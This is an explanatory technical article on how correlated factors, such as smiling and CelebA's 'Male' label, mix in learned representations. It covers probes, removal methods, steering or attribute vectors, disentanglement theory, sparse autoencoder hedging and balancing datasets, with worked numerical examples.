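# Separating correlated factors in learned representations: balanced probes, removal methods and the addition of edits

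## What does it mean for two factors to be mixed in a representation?

A representation is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes for an input at one of its layers. For example, a network might turn the pixels of a face photograph into a list of perhaps 128 numbers after several layers, and the later layers work from that list. A factor is a property of the input that can vary between examples, such as whether the person is smiling. Many papers use the terms "concept" or "attribute" instead. To read a factor, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the factor from the vector while the network stays fixed. To change a factor, they add an edit vector to the representation and run the rest of the network on the result. Researchers usually call the edit vector a steering vector in work on language models and an attribute vector in work on images.

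Two factors are mixed when a method aimed at one of them also picks up, wipes out or alters the other. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, ran into this with smiles. He used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes/no labels for 40 properties, and a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a vector and rebuilds the image from it. He averaged the vectors of the smiling faces, subtracted the average for the unsmiling ones, and took the difference as a smile vector. Adding it to a face produced a smile. Subtracting it took the smile away and also made the face look more male, an effect he noticed in an online service that added and removed smiles automatically. The cause lay in the photographs:

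| | Male | Not male |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% |

Each entry is a cell, one combination of factor values. About 40% of the men smile and 53% of the women. (White's text puts these at 42% and 58%, but those are the shares of men and women in the whole collection.)

A factor in this sense depends on the quality of its labels. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) declined to edit faces along CelebA's "Male" label because the edit would change several features that annotators read as signs of gender and would give no information about gender identity. "Male" below means the CelebA label.

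### Association, overlap and dependence

The word "correlated" covers three different facts about two factors, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Association between two factors is a property of the dataset and doesn't depend on any network. If factors A and B are each either present or absent, β is the share of inputs with A that also have B, minus the share of inputs without A that have B. In White's table, 35% of smiling faces and 48% of unsmiling faces are male, so β for smiling and male is about −0.13. For smiling and an open mouth, the shares are 75% and 23%, so β is 0.52. Choosing different photographs can change β.

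If a network encodes each factor along a direction in its representation, the cosine ρ of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. Associated factors sometimes get overlapping directions, but β alone does not determine ρ, because the number of dimensions and the training procedure also matter. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders on twelve features whose correlations run in a circle, much like those between the months of the year in ordinary text. They kept these correlations the same and varied the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the twelve directions in a circle, with correlated neighbours side by side. With six to ten, it put features into opposite pairs and used a non-linear step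 to cancel the interference. With twelve, it gave each feature a direction at right angles to all the others. In a larger version with 10,000 words from Wikipedia text, related words clustered together in 200 dimensions and less so in 800, but the clusters returned when training penalised large weights.

Dependence means that the model's output for one factor changes when the other factor changes. Denton and colleagues tested this on a classifier that they had trained to detect smiles in CelebA. They built a generator of artificial faces and fitted edit vectors for makeup, age, stubble and other properties, each on data in which smiling was equally common with and without the property. They then applied the edits and found that the smile prediction flipped on some faces whose mouths looked the same before and after. Error rates on real photographs also suggest dependence, since the classifier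 wrongly reported a smile on 19% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup and on 12% of those without. The editing experiment is limited because the researchers judged by eye that the mouths had not changed, and because the makeup edit often altered the hair too, so the classifier may have responded to something correlated with makeup.

A model can reproduce an association in its training data almost unchanged. *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs* (2021) reports that fewer men than women smile in CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of the same faces, and that a generator trained on it produces the same imbalance. But dependence can also appear when the data at hand contain no association. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), the researchers extracted edit vectors for language-model behaviours from multiple-choice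 questions. They randomised whether "A" or "B" stood for the behaviour they wanted, which took β to zero for the letter, but the effect of the vectors still varied with the letter. On many of the least reliable datasets, the edit pushed nearly half of the inputs the wrong way.

### The additive model of cell means

How much of B ends up in a vector for A? A simple model gives an exact answer. Write h for the representation, and suppose that the average representation in each cell is a sum of separate contributions:

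E[h | A=a, B=b] = μ + aδ_A + bδ_B

Here a and b are 0 or 1, μ is the average for inputs with neither factor, and δ_A and δ_B are the shifts that A and B bring. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) call a set of vectors with this structure decomposable. They prove that a set is decomposable exactly when the difference between two cells does not depend on what the cells have in common. For example, the step from unsmiling to smiling must be the same for men as for women.

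Now take the plain difference of means, as White did. Among inputs with A, a share P(B=1 | A=1) also have B, so their average is μ + δ_A + P(B=1 | A=1)δ_B. Inputs without A average μ + P(B=1 | A=0)δ_B. Subtracting one from the other cancels μ and leaves

E[h | A=1] − E[h | A=0] = δ_A + βδ_B

The plain vector for A is the true shift for A plus β times the shift for B. In White's faces, β is −0.13, so the smile vector is δ_smile − 0.13δ_male. Subtracting it to remove a smile also adds 0.13δ_male, which is the direction of the error he saw. The visibility of the error depends on the length of δ_male as well as on β, so a weak association with a factor that changes the whole face can cause a more visible error than a strong association with a minor detail.

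In a two-dimensional example, let μ be (0, 0), δ_A be (2, 0) and δ_B be (0, 3). The true directions are at right angles, so ρ is 0. Each factor is present in half of the inputs, but the two tend to occur together. B is present in 80% of the inputs with A and 20% of those without A, so β is 0.6.

| Cell | Mean | Share, correlated data | Share, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 40% | 25% |
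| A only | (2, 0) | 10% | 25% |
| B only | (0, 3) | 10% | 25% |
| Both | (2, 3) | 40% | 25% |

In the correlated data, the inputs with A average (2, 2.4) and those without A average (0, 0.6), so the plain vector for A is the difference, (2, 1.8). For B, the averages are (1.6, 3) and (0.4, 0), so the plain vector is (1.2, 3). These two vectors have a cosine of 0.90, which is an angle of 26 degrees. The averaging created all of this overlap, but someone who measured the angle would conclude that the network stores A and B in nearly the same place. Subtracting the plain A vector from an input that has both factors, at (2, 3), gives (0, 1.2), which removes all of A but also 60% of B.

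Balancing the four cells fixes this. With a quarter of the data in each, the inputs with A average (2, 1.5), those without A average (0, 1.5), and the difference is (2, 0), which is exactly δ_A. The cells don't have to be equal in size, because β is zero whenever B is equally common with and without A, whatever B's overall share. Trager and colleagues prove a more general version: if the weights on the cells treat the factors as independent, weighted averages give the closest additive approximation to any set of cell vectors. White balanced his data by replicating examples from the smaller cells, and the male features no longer appeared when he removed a smile. *Smiles in Profiles* (2022) describes a similar method for editing profile photographs, which gives the two groups of images the same distribution of the other observed attributes before taking the difference of means. Balancing sets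 β to zero only for factors that someone has labelled.

The derivation also assumes that the contributions add, which they may not. Suppose that inputs with both factors have an extra shift γ on top of δ_A + δ_B. The plain difference for A becomes δ_A + βδ_B + P(B=1 | A=1)γ, and balancing the cells leaves δ_A + γ/2. This is the average effect of A, but it is wrong for both groups, because A shifts inputs by δ_A where B is absent and by δ_A + γ where B is present. Trager and colleagues give the example of "green house", whose meaning is not the sum of a colour and a building.

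Real networks only partly fit the additive model. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, tested several families of image models, including CLIP, which places pictures and captions in a common space. Using image sets with known combinations of factors such as shape, colour and position, they measured how much of the variation in the representations a sum of one vector per factor could explain, after discarding variation irrelevant to the factors and rescaling the rest. The sum explained a share of 0.4 to 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, so it is a fair first approximation but leaves roughly half of the variation unexplained. Directions for different factors were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

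### Reading, removing and changing

People who try to separate smiling from gender may have any of three goals. They may want to read one factor alone, with a probe whose smile score doesn't change when only gender differs. They may want to remove one factor and keep the other, so that no probe of a given type can predict gender from the representation but smiling is still readable. Or they may want to change one factor and keep the other constant, as a smile vector is meant to do. Removing smiling makes smiling and unsmiling faces indistinguishable, whereas changing it turns an unsmiling face into a smiling one. Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) state the requirements formally in *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics*, a survey of autoencoders for language. Reading requires that some simple function recover the factor from the vector. Change requires that the edited output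 show the target value with at least a chosen probability, and that every other factor stay within a chosen distance of its original value. A representation can meet the requirement for reading but not those for change.

Geometry alone can make the goals conflict. If δ_A stays at (2, 0) but δ_B is (3, 3), the directions overlap with a cosine of 0.71. A probe for A that is unaffected by B must be orthogonal to (3, 3), and (1, −1) works. But (1, −1) equals δ_A − ⅓δ_B, so adding it as an edit switches A on and also takes away a third of B. The vector that changes only A is (2, 0), which is a poor probe for A because the presence of B raises its score by 6 and the presence of A by only 4. Removal also damages B, since projecting out the direction of A deletes the first coordinate and reduces B from (3, 3) to (0, 3). These conflicts disappear when ρ is zero, but removal can still fail if A and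 B are associated in the data. In the 80/20 data of the earlier example, a classifier without the first coordinate can still predict A from B with 80% accuracy.

In language models, the direction that best detects a factor is not always the best one for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions, from the difference of means to a probe that corrects for the spread of examples within each class, which can come from a second factor that varies there. They scaled every edit to have the same side effect on unrelated text. In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, while the difference of means did so 60–89% of the time. For truthfulness, though, the best probe directions shifted the models' preference for true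 answers only 21–64% as far as the difference of means did. This gap depends on the factor, since for sentiment the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means.

The best layer for reading a factor can differ from the best layer for editing it, just as the best directions can. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), which studies models that handle several kinds of input, finds that reading works best where the information has fully formed, while editing generally works best earlier, before the model's choice of word is fixed. Some information can't be edited this way at all. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a medical language model answered 65.1% of exam questions correctly. An edit along a probe's direction raised this to 66.7%, a gain that could be due to chance, and doubling the edit's strength lowered it to 61.4%.

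Conversely, an edit can change a model's output even when a decoder fails to find the answer in its representations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers edits that make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. In one Llama model, the edit produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to its intermediate representations, had the answer among its top ten words in under 6% of cases. This evidence is limited because a trained probe might have found what the logit lens missed.

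Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the result closest to the problem of correlated factors in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They labelled sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and trained probes that predicted each factor well and performed at chance on the others. They also extracted features with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a representation through a few active components at a time, and most of these features tracked a single factor. But editing the feature that best matched one factor often changed several other factors too.

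## What do networks learn from correlated factors, and when can the factors be separated at all?

Balancing the cells requires some examples in each. Suppose every smiling face in a collection is male and every unsmiling face is not. Then two of the four cells are empty, and β is 1. Under the additive model, the data give the average for inputs with neither factor, μ, and the average for inputs with both, μ + δ_A + δ_B. The difference between these averages is the sum of the two shifts, but it doesn't determine each shift separately. If the averages are (0, 0) and (2, 3), the shifts could be (2, 0) and (0, 3), or (1, 1) and (1, 2), or any other pair that adds up to (2, 3). More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of the sum more precise. Labels don't help either, because the smile labels and the gender labels are identical and lead to the same probe. Separating the factors requires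 outside knowledge, such as which parts of a face a smile moves.

A few exceptions make it possible to separate the shifts. If the collection also has some smiling women, their average is μ + δ_A, so subtracting μ gives δ_A, and δ_B follows. One extra cell is enough if the shifts add. If the combination has an extra shift γ of its own, all four cells are needed.

Rare exceptions still give poor estimates. The average of ten faces is ten times as noisy as the average of 1,000. If each factor is present in half of the inputs and a researcher estimates both shifts together by regression, the variance of each estimate is 1/(1 − β²) times what it would be with independent factors. The variance is 1.6 times as large when β is 0.6, and 25 times as large when β is 0.98, where only 1% of the inputs are exceptions. A network may also learn little from so few examples, because they hardly affect its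 average error.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Much of the early work on this problem used no labels. Researchers hoped that a network trained only to compress and rebuild images would learn a disentangled representation, in which each dimension follows one factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that this is impossible without further assumptions, even when the factors are independent (*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2018).

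For example, suppose an object's size and viewing angle vary independently, each with the same bell-curve distribution around zero. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables, (size + angle)/√2 and (size − angle)/√2. These are also independent and have the same bell curves, so a generator that takes them as input and undoes the rotation internally produces exactly the same collection of images. The images alone therefore can't show whether the underlying factors are size and angle or these two mixtures of them.

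The general proof extends this trick to other distributions with a one-to-one map f. The map converts each factor to its percentile and then to the matching point on a bell curve, mixes all the factors with a rotation or reflection, and reverses the conversions. Infinitely many maps can be built this way, and each leaves the distribution of the factors unchanged even though every output depends on every input (∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere).

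The theorem assumes that the factors are continuous and independent, that the learner sees only single unlabelled inputs, and that any generator is allowed. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one. They also pointed out that real data may have structure that a well-chosen network design could exploit, but they found little evidence that existing methods did so reliably. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, and the random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. They found no way to identify the good models without labels.

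### What correlation adds to the problem

The methods in that study were variational autoencoders with added pressure towards independent dimensions. When the factors themselves are dependent, this pressure works against separating them. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with foot length and body height. A generator with one independent input for each would often produce tall people with tiny feet, who are rare in the data. A generator with one input for overall size and another for departures from the usual proportions can match the data better. The paper proves that if the model's inputs are independent and the true factors are not, only a representation that mixes the factors can reach the best possible fit. If the true factors are also independent, a separated representation can fit as well as a mixed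 one.

To see what happens in practice, they trained 4,260 models on standard collections of simple images. Shapes3D shows an object in a coloured room, dSprites shows flat shapes, and MPI3D shows a robot arm. In each training set they chose two factors and sampled them close to a straight line, so that large objects, for instance, mostly appeared at large viewing angles. The width of the band around the line, σ, set the strength of the correlation: 0.2 of the factor's range was the strongest and 0.7 the weakest. All other factors varied freely. They then scored how hard it was to assign the two factors to different dimensions, with higher scores for more mixing:

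| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Two joints of the arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The median score for the other pairs of factors stayed near 0.09, 0.13 and 0.16 in the three collections. Correlation therefore had a large effect in Shapes3D and a modest one elsewhere. The networks still separated weakly correlated factors fairly well.

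Under strong correlation, two dimensions typically each mixed the two factors. One followed the trend in the data, making the object larger and turning it at the same time, while the other made small changes across the trend. This is the "size and proportions" solution of the foot-length example. The mixed codes still preserved the information. When Träuble and colleagues gave one of these models large objects at small angles, a combination with zero probability in its training data, it reconstructed them. The codes for these objects also fell about where they would if the grid of training codes extended outwards.

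Because the information was still there, a small number of labels was enough to repair much of the damage after training. The researchers found the two dimensions that best predicted the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from those dimensions to the true values, and replaced the dimensions with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled images, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next strongest. With 10,000 labels, the score at the strongest correlation fell only slightly further, to 0.15. The linear regression failed when the mixing had spread beyond two dimensions or when a factor, such as colour, had no natural order. A small non-linear network did better in those cases.

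Their other repair trained the model on pairs of images that differed in one factor, without a label for which one. For each pair, the training procedure estimated which dimensions had not changed and gave both images the same value in those dimensions. This often separated the factors perfectly, however strong the correlation was. The pairs followed the same correlation, so if the angle changed, it changed only within the narrow range usual for objects of that size. Even such a small change shows the effect of varying the angle alone, which single images do not. Consecutive video frames could supply pairs like these, but nobody can photograph the same person with only a protected attribute such as race changed.

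### Independence given the label

A network can mix correlated factors even when every factor is labelled. Suppose a network splits its representation into one part for smiling and another for gender, and is trained to predict each factor from its own part. If the evidence for a smile is unclear, gender helps predict it in correlated data, so the smile part also encodes gender. A common remedy is to penalise the mutual information between the parts, which measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other and is zero only when they are independent.

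But two parts that perfectly predict correlated factors cannot be independent. In data where 80% of smiling faces and 20% of unsmiling faces are male, a part that perfectly predicts smiling also predicts gender with 80% accuracy, and so it partly predicts the gender part. Each factor carries one bit, and they share 0.28 bits. If that shared information is removed from the parts, at least one of them no longer perfectly predicts its factor. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any two factors that share information.

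They proposed a penalty on conditional mutual information instead. For parts z₁ and z₂ and factors s₁ and s₂, the conditions are

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0

In the example, the smile part must be independent of the gender part among smiling faces, among unsmiling faces, among men and among women. A smile part that contains only the smile label passes, since it is constant within each smile group. One that also contains information about beards fails, because it still predicts the gender part among smiling faces. The penalty therefore permits the dependence that comes from the factors themselves and removes the rest.

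A small regression problem shows the difference in numbers. Funke and colleagues generated two factors with a correlation of 0.8, added noise to a measurement of each, and estimated the factors from the measurements. They then tested the estimates on data without the correlation:

| Training objective | Weight on own measurement | Weight on the other | Variance explained, correlated data | Variance explained, uncorrelated data |
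|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.81 | 0.14 | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| With independent parts | 1.07 | −0.46 | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| With conditionally independent parts | 1 | 0 | 90.9% | 90.9% |

When trained only for accuracy, the model estimated each factor partly from the other factor's measurement, which helped until the correlation disappeared. Requiring the estimates to be fully independent made the model subtract the other measurement, which reduced accuracy on both correlated and uncorrelated data. With the conditional penalty, the model based each estimate only on that factor's own measurement, which lowered accuracy on the correlated data by one percentage point.

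No formula gives the mutual information for images, so Funke and colleagues used an adversarial network. Within each batch, they shuffled the representations of training examples that shared a value of one factor, joining the smile part of one face's representation to the gender part of another's. The adversary learned to tell shuffled combinations from original ones, and the encoder learned to make them indistinguishable. They tested this on CelebA faces chosen so that most men smiled and most women did not, again with a correlation of 0.8. The classifier trained only for accuracy misclassified 49% of the unsmiling men, compared with 25% with the conditional penalty.

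This method needs categorical labels, computation that grows with the number of factors and values, and someone to decide which correlations the model should ignore. It also needs examples that are exceptions to the correlation. If the smile and gender labels always match, swapping the two parts changes neither the accuracy nor the penalty, so training doesn't determine which part represents smiling.

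### Combinations that are possible but rare

A conditional penalty requires labels. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) worked without labels and replaced the assumption of independence with a weaker one, that every combination of factor values is possible, even if some are rare. For example, cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. Under this assumption, the support of the factors (the set of combinations with non-zero probability) contains every combination of the factors' individual values.

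Their penalty measures how far a representation is from this condition. For each pair of dimensions, it takes all combinations of the values that occur in a batch of training examples and measures the largest distance from any combination to its nearest real example. This is a form of the Hausdorff distance between two sets.

Suppose two factors each range from −1 to 1 and their combinations fill the whole square, though two corners contain few points. A representation that stores the factors separately fills its bounding box, so its distance is zero. If the representation stores their sum and difference, each divided by √2, the square becomes a diamond. The corners of the box around the diamond are empty, and each is at a distance of 1 from the nearest data point. Training can reduce the penalty by turning the diamond back into a square. The sparse corners don't hinder this, though they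 would under a penalty for dependence.

Roth and colleagues added the penalty to a beta-VAE, a variational autoencoder with stronger pressure towards independence (the name has nothing to do with the association β). They trained on correlated versions of Shapes3D and tested on uncorrelated data. These are median scores out of 100, where 100 means that each dimension is informative about one factor only:

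| Correlated in training | Beta-VAE | With support penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One pair of factors | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| One factor with all others | 38.0 | 63.5 |

The penalty improved the scores in every row, but they still fell as more factors became correlated. On dSprites, a single correlated pair reduced the score from 49.9 to 19.7 even with the penalty. The impossibility theorem also still applies under the weaker assumption. The maps that Locatello and colleagues constructed carry the support onto itself, so a mixed representation can have a perfectly square support. Roth and colleagues accept this and rely on the autoencoder's design to favour simpler solutions. If a combination of factor values truly never occurs, the support of the correct representation has an empty corner, which increases the penalty.

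### Sparse autoencoders and feature hedging

Researchers studying language models have returned to the problem of separating factors without labels, using a different assumption called sparsity. They assume that only a few of the many factors a model can represent are present in any one input. Sparse autoencoders use this assumption to learn a large dictionary of components, called latents. Each latent has an encoder that determines when it is active and a decoder direction that it adds to the reconstructed representation. Ideally, each latent represents one factor.

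Correlation between factors can make an autoencoder mix them in one latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed this with artificial representations made from two factors, A and B, whose directions were at right angles. Their autoencoder had a single latent, so it had room for only one factor. When A and B were independent, the latent matched A. When B occurred in 20% of the inputs with A and never without it, the latent pointed mostly along A but also partly along B, and its cosine with B was about a quarter of its cosine with A. When B was less common with A than without it, the latent had a negative component along B. The error has the same sign as β, as it does for a difference of means.

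The autoencoder mixes some of B into the latent for A because this lowers the squared error it is trained to minimise. Let both directions have length 1, and consider the inputs with A, of which 20% also have B. A latent that reconstructs only A has no error on 80% of these inputs and an error of 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.20. Adding 0.2 of B every time leaves some error in every reconstruction but lowers the average to 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. A strong penalty on activity prevented it for weak positive correlations but not for negative ones. Giving the autoencoder a latent for each factor also prevented it when the factors were merely correlated.

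The true factors in a real language model are unknown, and even very large dictionaries seem to miss some. Chanin and colleagues therefore looked for hedging indirectly in Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google. They added 64 new latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. An old latent that had absorbed part of a factor should lose that part once the factor has its own latent. The shift was large in dictionaries of up to about 4,000 latents and much smaller in wider ones, but still above zero at 65,536. In one case, the new latent was active on links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most was active on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

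Wider dictionaries are prone to a different error, called absorption, when one factor implies another. For example, a latent for American cities may fail to activate on Detroit because a separate Detroit latent covers that case. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance absorption against the error in narrower dictionaries, using an autoencoder that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. An intermediate weighting improved several scores, but not the score for removing spurious concepts, which was better with more weight on the small dictionaries. They could not explain the discrepancy.

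Whether an autoencoder separates correlated factors depends on how many latents can be active at once, as well as on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data with five factors, two of them present on average, and started an autoencoder at the correct solution. When they allowed 1.8 active latents per input instead of 2, training moved the autoencoder away from that solution. The latents for four of the factors each came to include part of the fifth, which was correlated with them all. In a larger test with 50 factors and 11 present on average, they allowed only five active latents. The trained dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the true one. Researchers who compare autoencoders by reconstruction error at a fixed level of sparsity, as is common, would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Allowing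 too many active latents also caused mixing but left many latents correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose the number of active latents by measuring the average overlap between decoder directions, which was lowest at the true number in their artificial data. In Gemma-2-2b, the number chosen this way matched the number at which probes using only a few latents performed best. By this measure, most commonly used autoencoders have too few active latents.

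*HiPACE* (2026) reports almost no hedging in Pythia-160m, another small language model, based on an average cosine of 0.94 between the encoder and decoder directions of the latents it examined. This is weak evidence against hedging, because Chanin and colleagues found that hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way. A badly mixed latent could therefore also have a cosine near 1.

A more serious difficulty is that the artificial factors in these experiments were at right angles, while a real network may store correlated factors in overlapping directions. Such overlap could be useful in the autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia words, because related words that appeared together strengthened each other's signals instead of corrupting them. Low overlap is therefore a doubtful sign that a dictionary is correct. If a latent for style sheets points partly towards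 HTML, the autoencoder may have mixed two factors, or it may have accurately reproduced the network's geometry. The four-concept study by Mueller and colleagues also showed that a clean latent does not guarantee a clean edit.

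## How can a probe be made to read one factor and not its correlate?

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a probe is trained on labels, but the labels don't determine which property of the input it uses. In the 80/20 data of the earlier example, a probe for A that reads only B is right 80% of the time, even if the representation doesn't encode A at all.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, produced this failure on purpose. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Negation words such as "nobody" and "never" are more common in contradictions, so a classifier can use them as a shortcut. To prevent this, they trained the classifier only on examples without negation words. They then froze this "clean" classifier and trained probes to detect negation in its representations, using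 datasets that differed in how often the negation and contradiction labels matched.

When the negation and contradiction labels matched in half of the examples, so that they were uncorrelated, the probe was right about 50% of the time, as expected if the network doesn't encode negation. As the share of matches rose, the probe's accuracy rose roughly in proportion, because it was reading contradiction, although the network hadn't changed. The same happened with artificial sentences, where the task was to detect number words and the unused factor was sentence length. The evidence that negation was absent is the 50% score, and a different kind of probe might have scored higher, but that would not explain why accuracy rose with the correlation.

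To measure how far a probe relies on a correlate, Kumar and colleagues looked at the rare cells, where the two labels disagree. Their spuriousness score compares the probe's accuracy in these cells with that of a clean probe:

ψ = |1 − (accuracy of the probe) / (accuracy of a clean probe)|

The clean probe is trained on data where the correlate has a single value and so cannot help. If the clean probe is right on 90% of the rare cases and the tested probe on 45%, the score is 0.5. The score rose with the correlation in all the probe experiments, including one where the representation did contain the target factor. In that experiment, the probe reached about 94.5% accuracy without any correlation, and as the correlation grew, it became more accurate while relying more on the wrong factor.

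### Why a probe uses a correlate that it doesn't need

In the negation experiment, the probe had no better feature to use than the correlate. But Kumar and colleagues also proved that a probe may use the correlate even when the target's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression, a common choice for probes, approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on data that a straight boundary can separate.

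Suppose one coordinate of the representation holds the evidence for A and another holds B, as +1 or −1. The training examples lie at four points:

| Example | Evidence for A | B | Distance, using A only | Distance, using both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With A, typical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| With A, exception | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Without A, typical | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Without A, exception | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

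A probe that uses only the first coordinate makes no errors and has a margin of 1. Giving both coordinates equal weight also makes no errors and widens the margin to 1.41, the largest possible here, so training favours it. But this probe can fail when a new input has A without B and the evidence for A is weak, for example when the coordinates are 0.5 and −1. The first probe still detects A, while the second adds the coordinates, gets a negative score and classifies A as absent.

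This happens because all the exceptions in the training set are far from the boundary. The theorem requires only that B predict A among the examples closest to the boundary of the A-only probe. When exceptions are rare, a training set may easily contain none near that boundary.

### Accurate probes that never saw their concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much ordinary probes depend on correlates in ResNet50, an image classifier. They trained a probe for each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, using 50 images with the object and 50 without.

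They then built a deliberately wrong probe for each object. For horses, they ran the ordinary probe on more images without horses and collected 50 that it misclassified as containing one. They labelled these images "horse" and trained a second probe to distinguish them from ordinary images without horses. None of the second probe's training images contained a horse, so the probe could only learn what the misclassified images had in common, such as pasture.

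On new images, half of which really contained the object, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the deliberately wrong ones 74%. The two directions had an average cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets. The high cosine is partly a product of the method, because images that score highly on one direction tend to produce a second direction close to it. The 74% is harder to attribute to the method, since it comes from real examples of the object, but some of it may reflect lookalikes. If the mistaken images for "horse" included donkeys, the second probe would have learned much of what a horse looks like.

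Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore proposed three measures to report alongside accuracy. Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random ones that don't contain the object. The segmentation score is the share of positive evidence that falls on the object when the probe's score is divided among the positions in the image. Augmentation robustness measures how little the score responds to a change that should not matter, such as flipping the image. If the change moves the representation by Δz and v is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, robustness is 1 minus the average of |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖.

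They compared several kinds of probe. One kind learned to match the outline of the object, and some versions gave a feature the same weight wherever it appeared in the image:

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
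| Ordinary classifier, same weight everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Trained on outlines, same weight everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

With random backgrounds, the ordinary probes lost most of their advantage over guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Pasting an object onto an unrelated scene also creates unnatural images, which may account for some of the loss. The probes trained on outlines lost much less and did best on hard accuracy, but someone has to supply the outlines, and many factors, such as sentiment, have none. The segmentation score depends on object size as well as the probe, because evidence spread evenly over an image would mostly miss a small object. Robustness to a changed background was between 0.91 and 0.99 for all probes, but a random direction in a space with so many dimensions would also score close to 1.

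More training data helped the classifiers but not the difference of means. The formula δ_A + βδ_B predicts this, because increasing the sample size without changing β leaves the same share of B in the vector.

### Balancing the cells as well as the classes

All the training and test sets in *Probing the Probes* contained as many images with the object as without. Balancing the classes in this way stops a probe from scoring well by always giving the more common answer, but it does nothing about a correlate. The following test sets of 100 inputs all have 50 with A and 50 without:

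| Test set | Both | A only | B only | Neither | β | Accuracy of a probe that reads only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes balanced | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.6 | 80% |
| B equally common in both classes | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| All cells equal | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50% |

In the top row, B is present in exactly half of the inputs overall, but the false probe still scores 80% because B is more common in one class of A than in the other. B needs to be equally common in both classes, in the training set and the test set alike. Balancing the training data removes the benefit of using B, and balancing the test data reveals a probe that uses it anyway. Reporting accuracy separately for each combination of A and B is more informative still, since a probe that reads only B is right on every example in two of the four combinations and wrong on every example in the other two.

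The simplest way to balance a dataset is to discard examples. A researcher finds the cell with the fewest examples and draws that many at random from every cell. The cells should be equal in size within both the training set and the test set. Each draw discards different examples, so repeating the draw and averaging the results uses more of the data. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions*, a brain-imaging study, repeated its analysis 100 times, each time with a new random subset of trials that balanced response direction and task rule.

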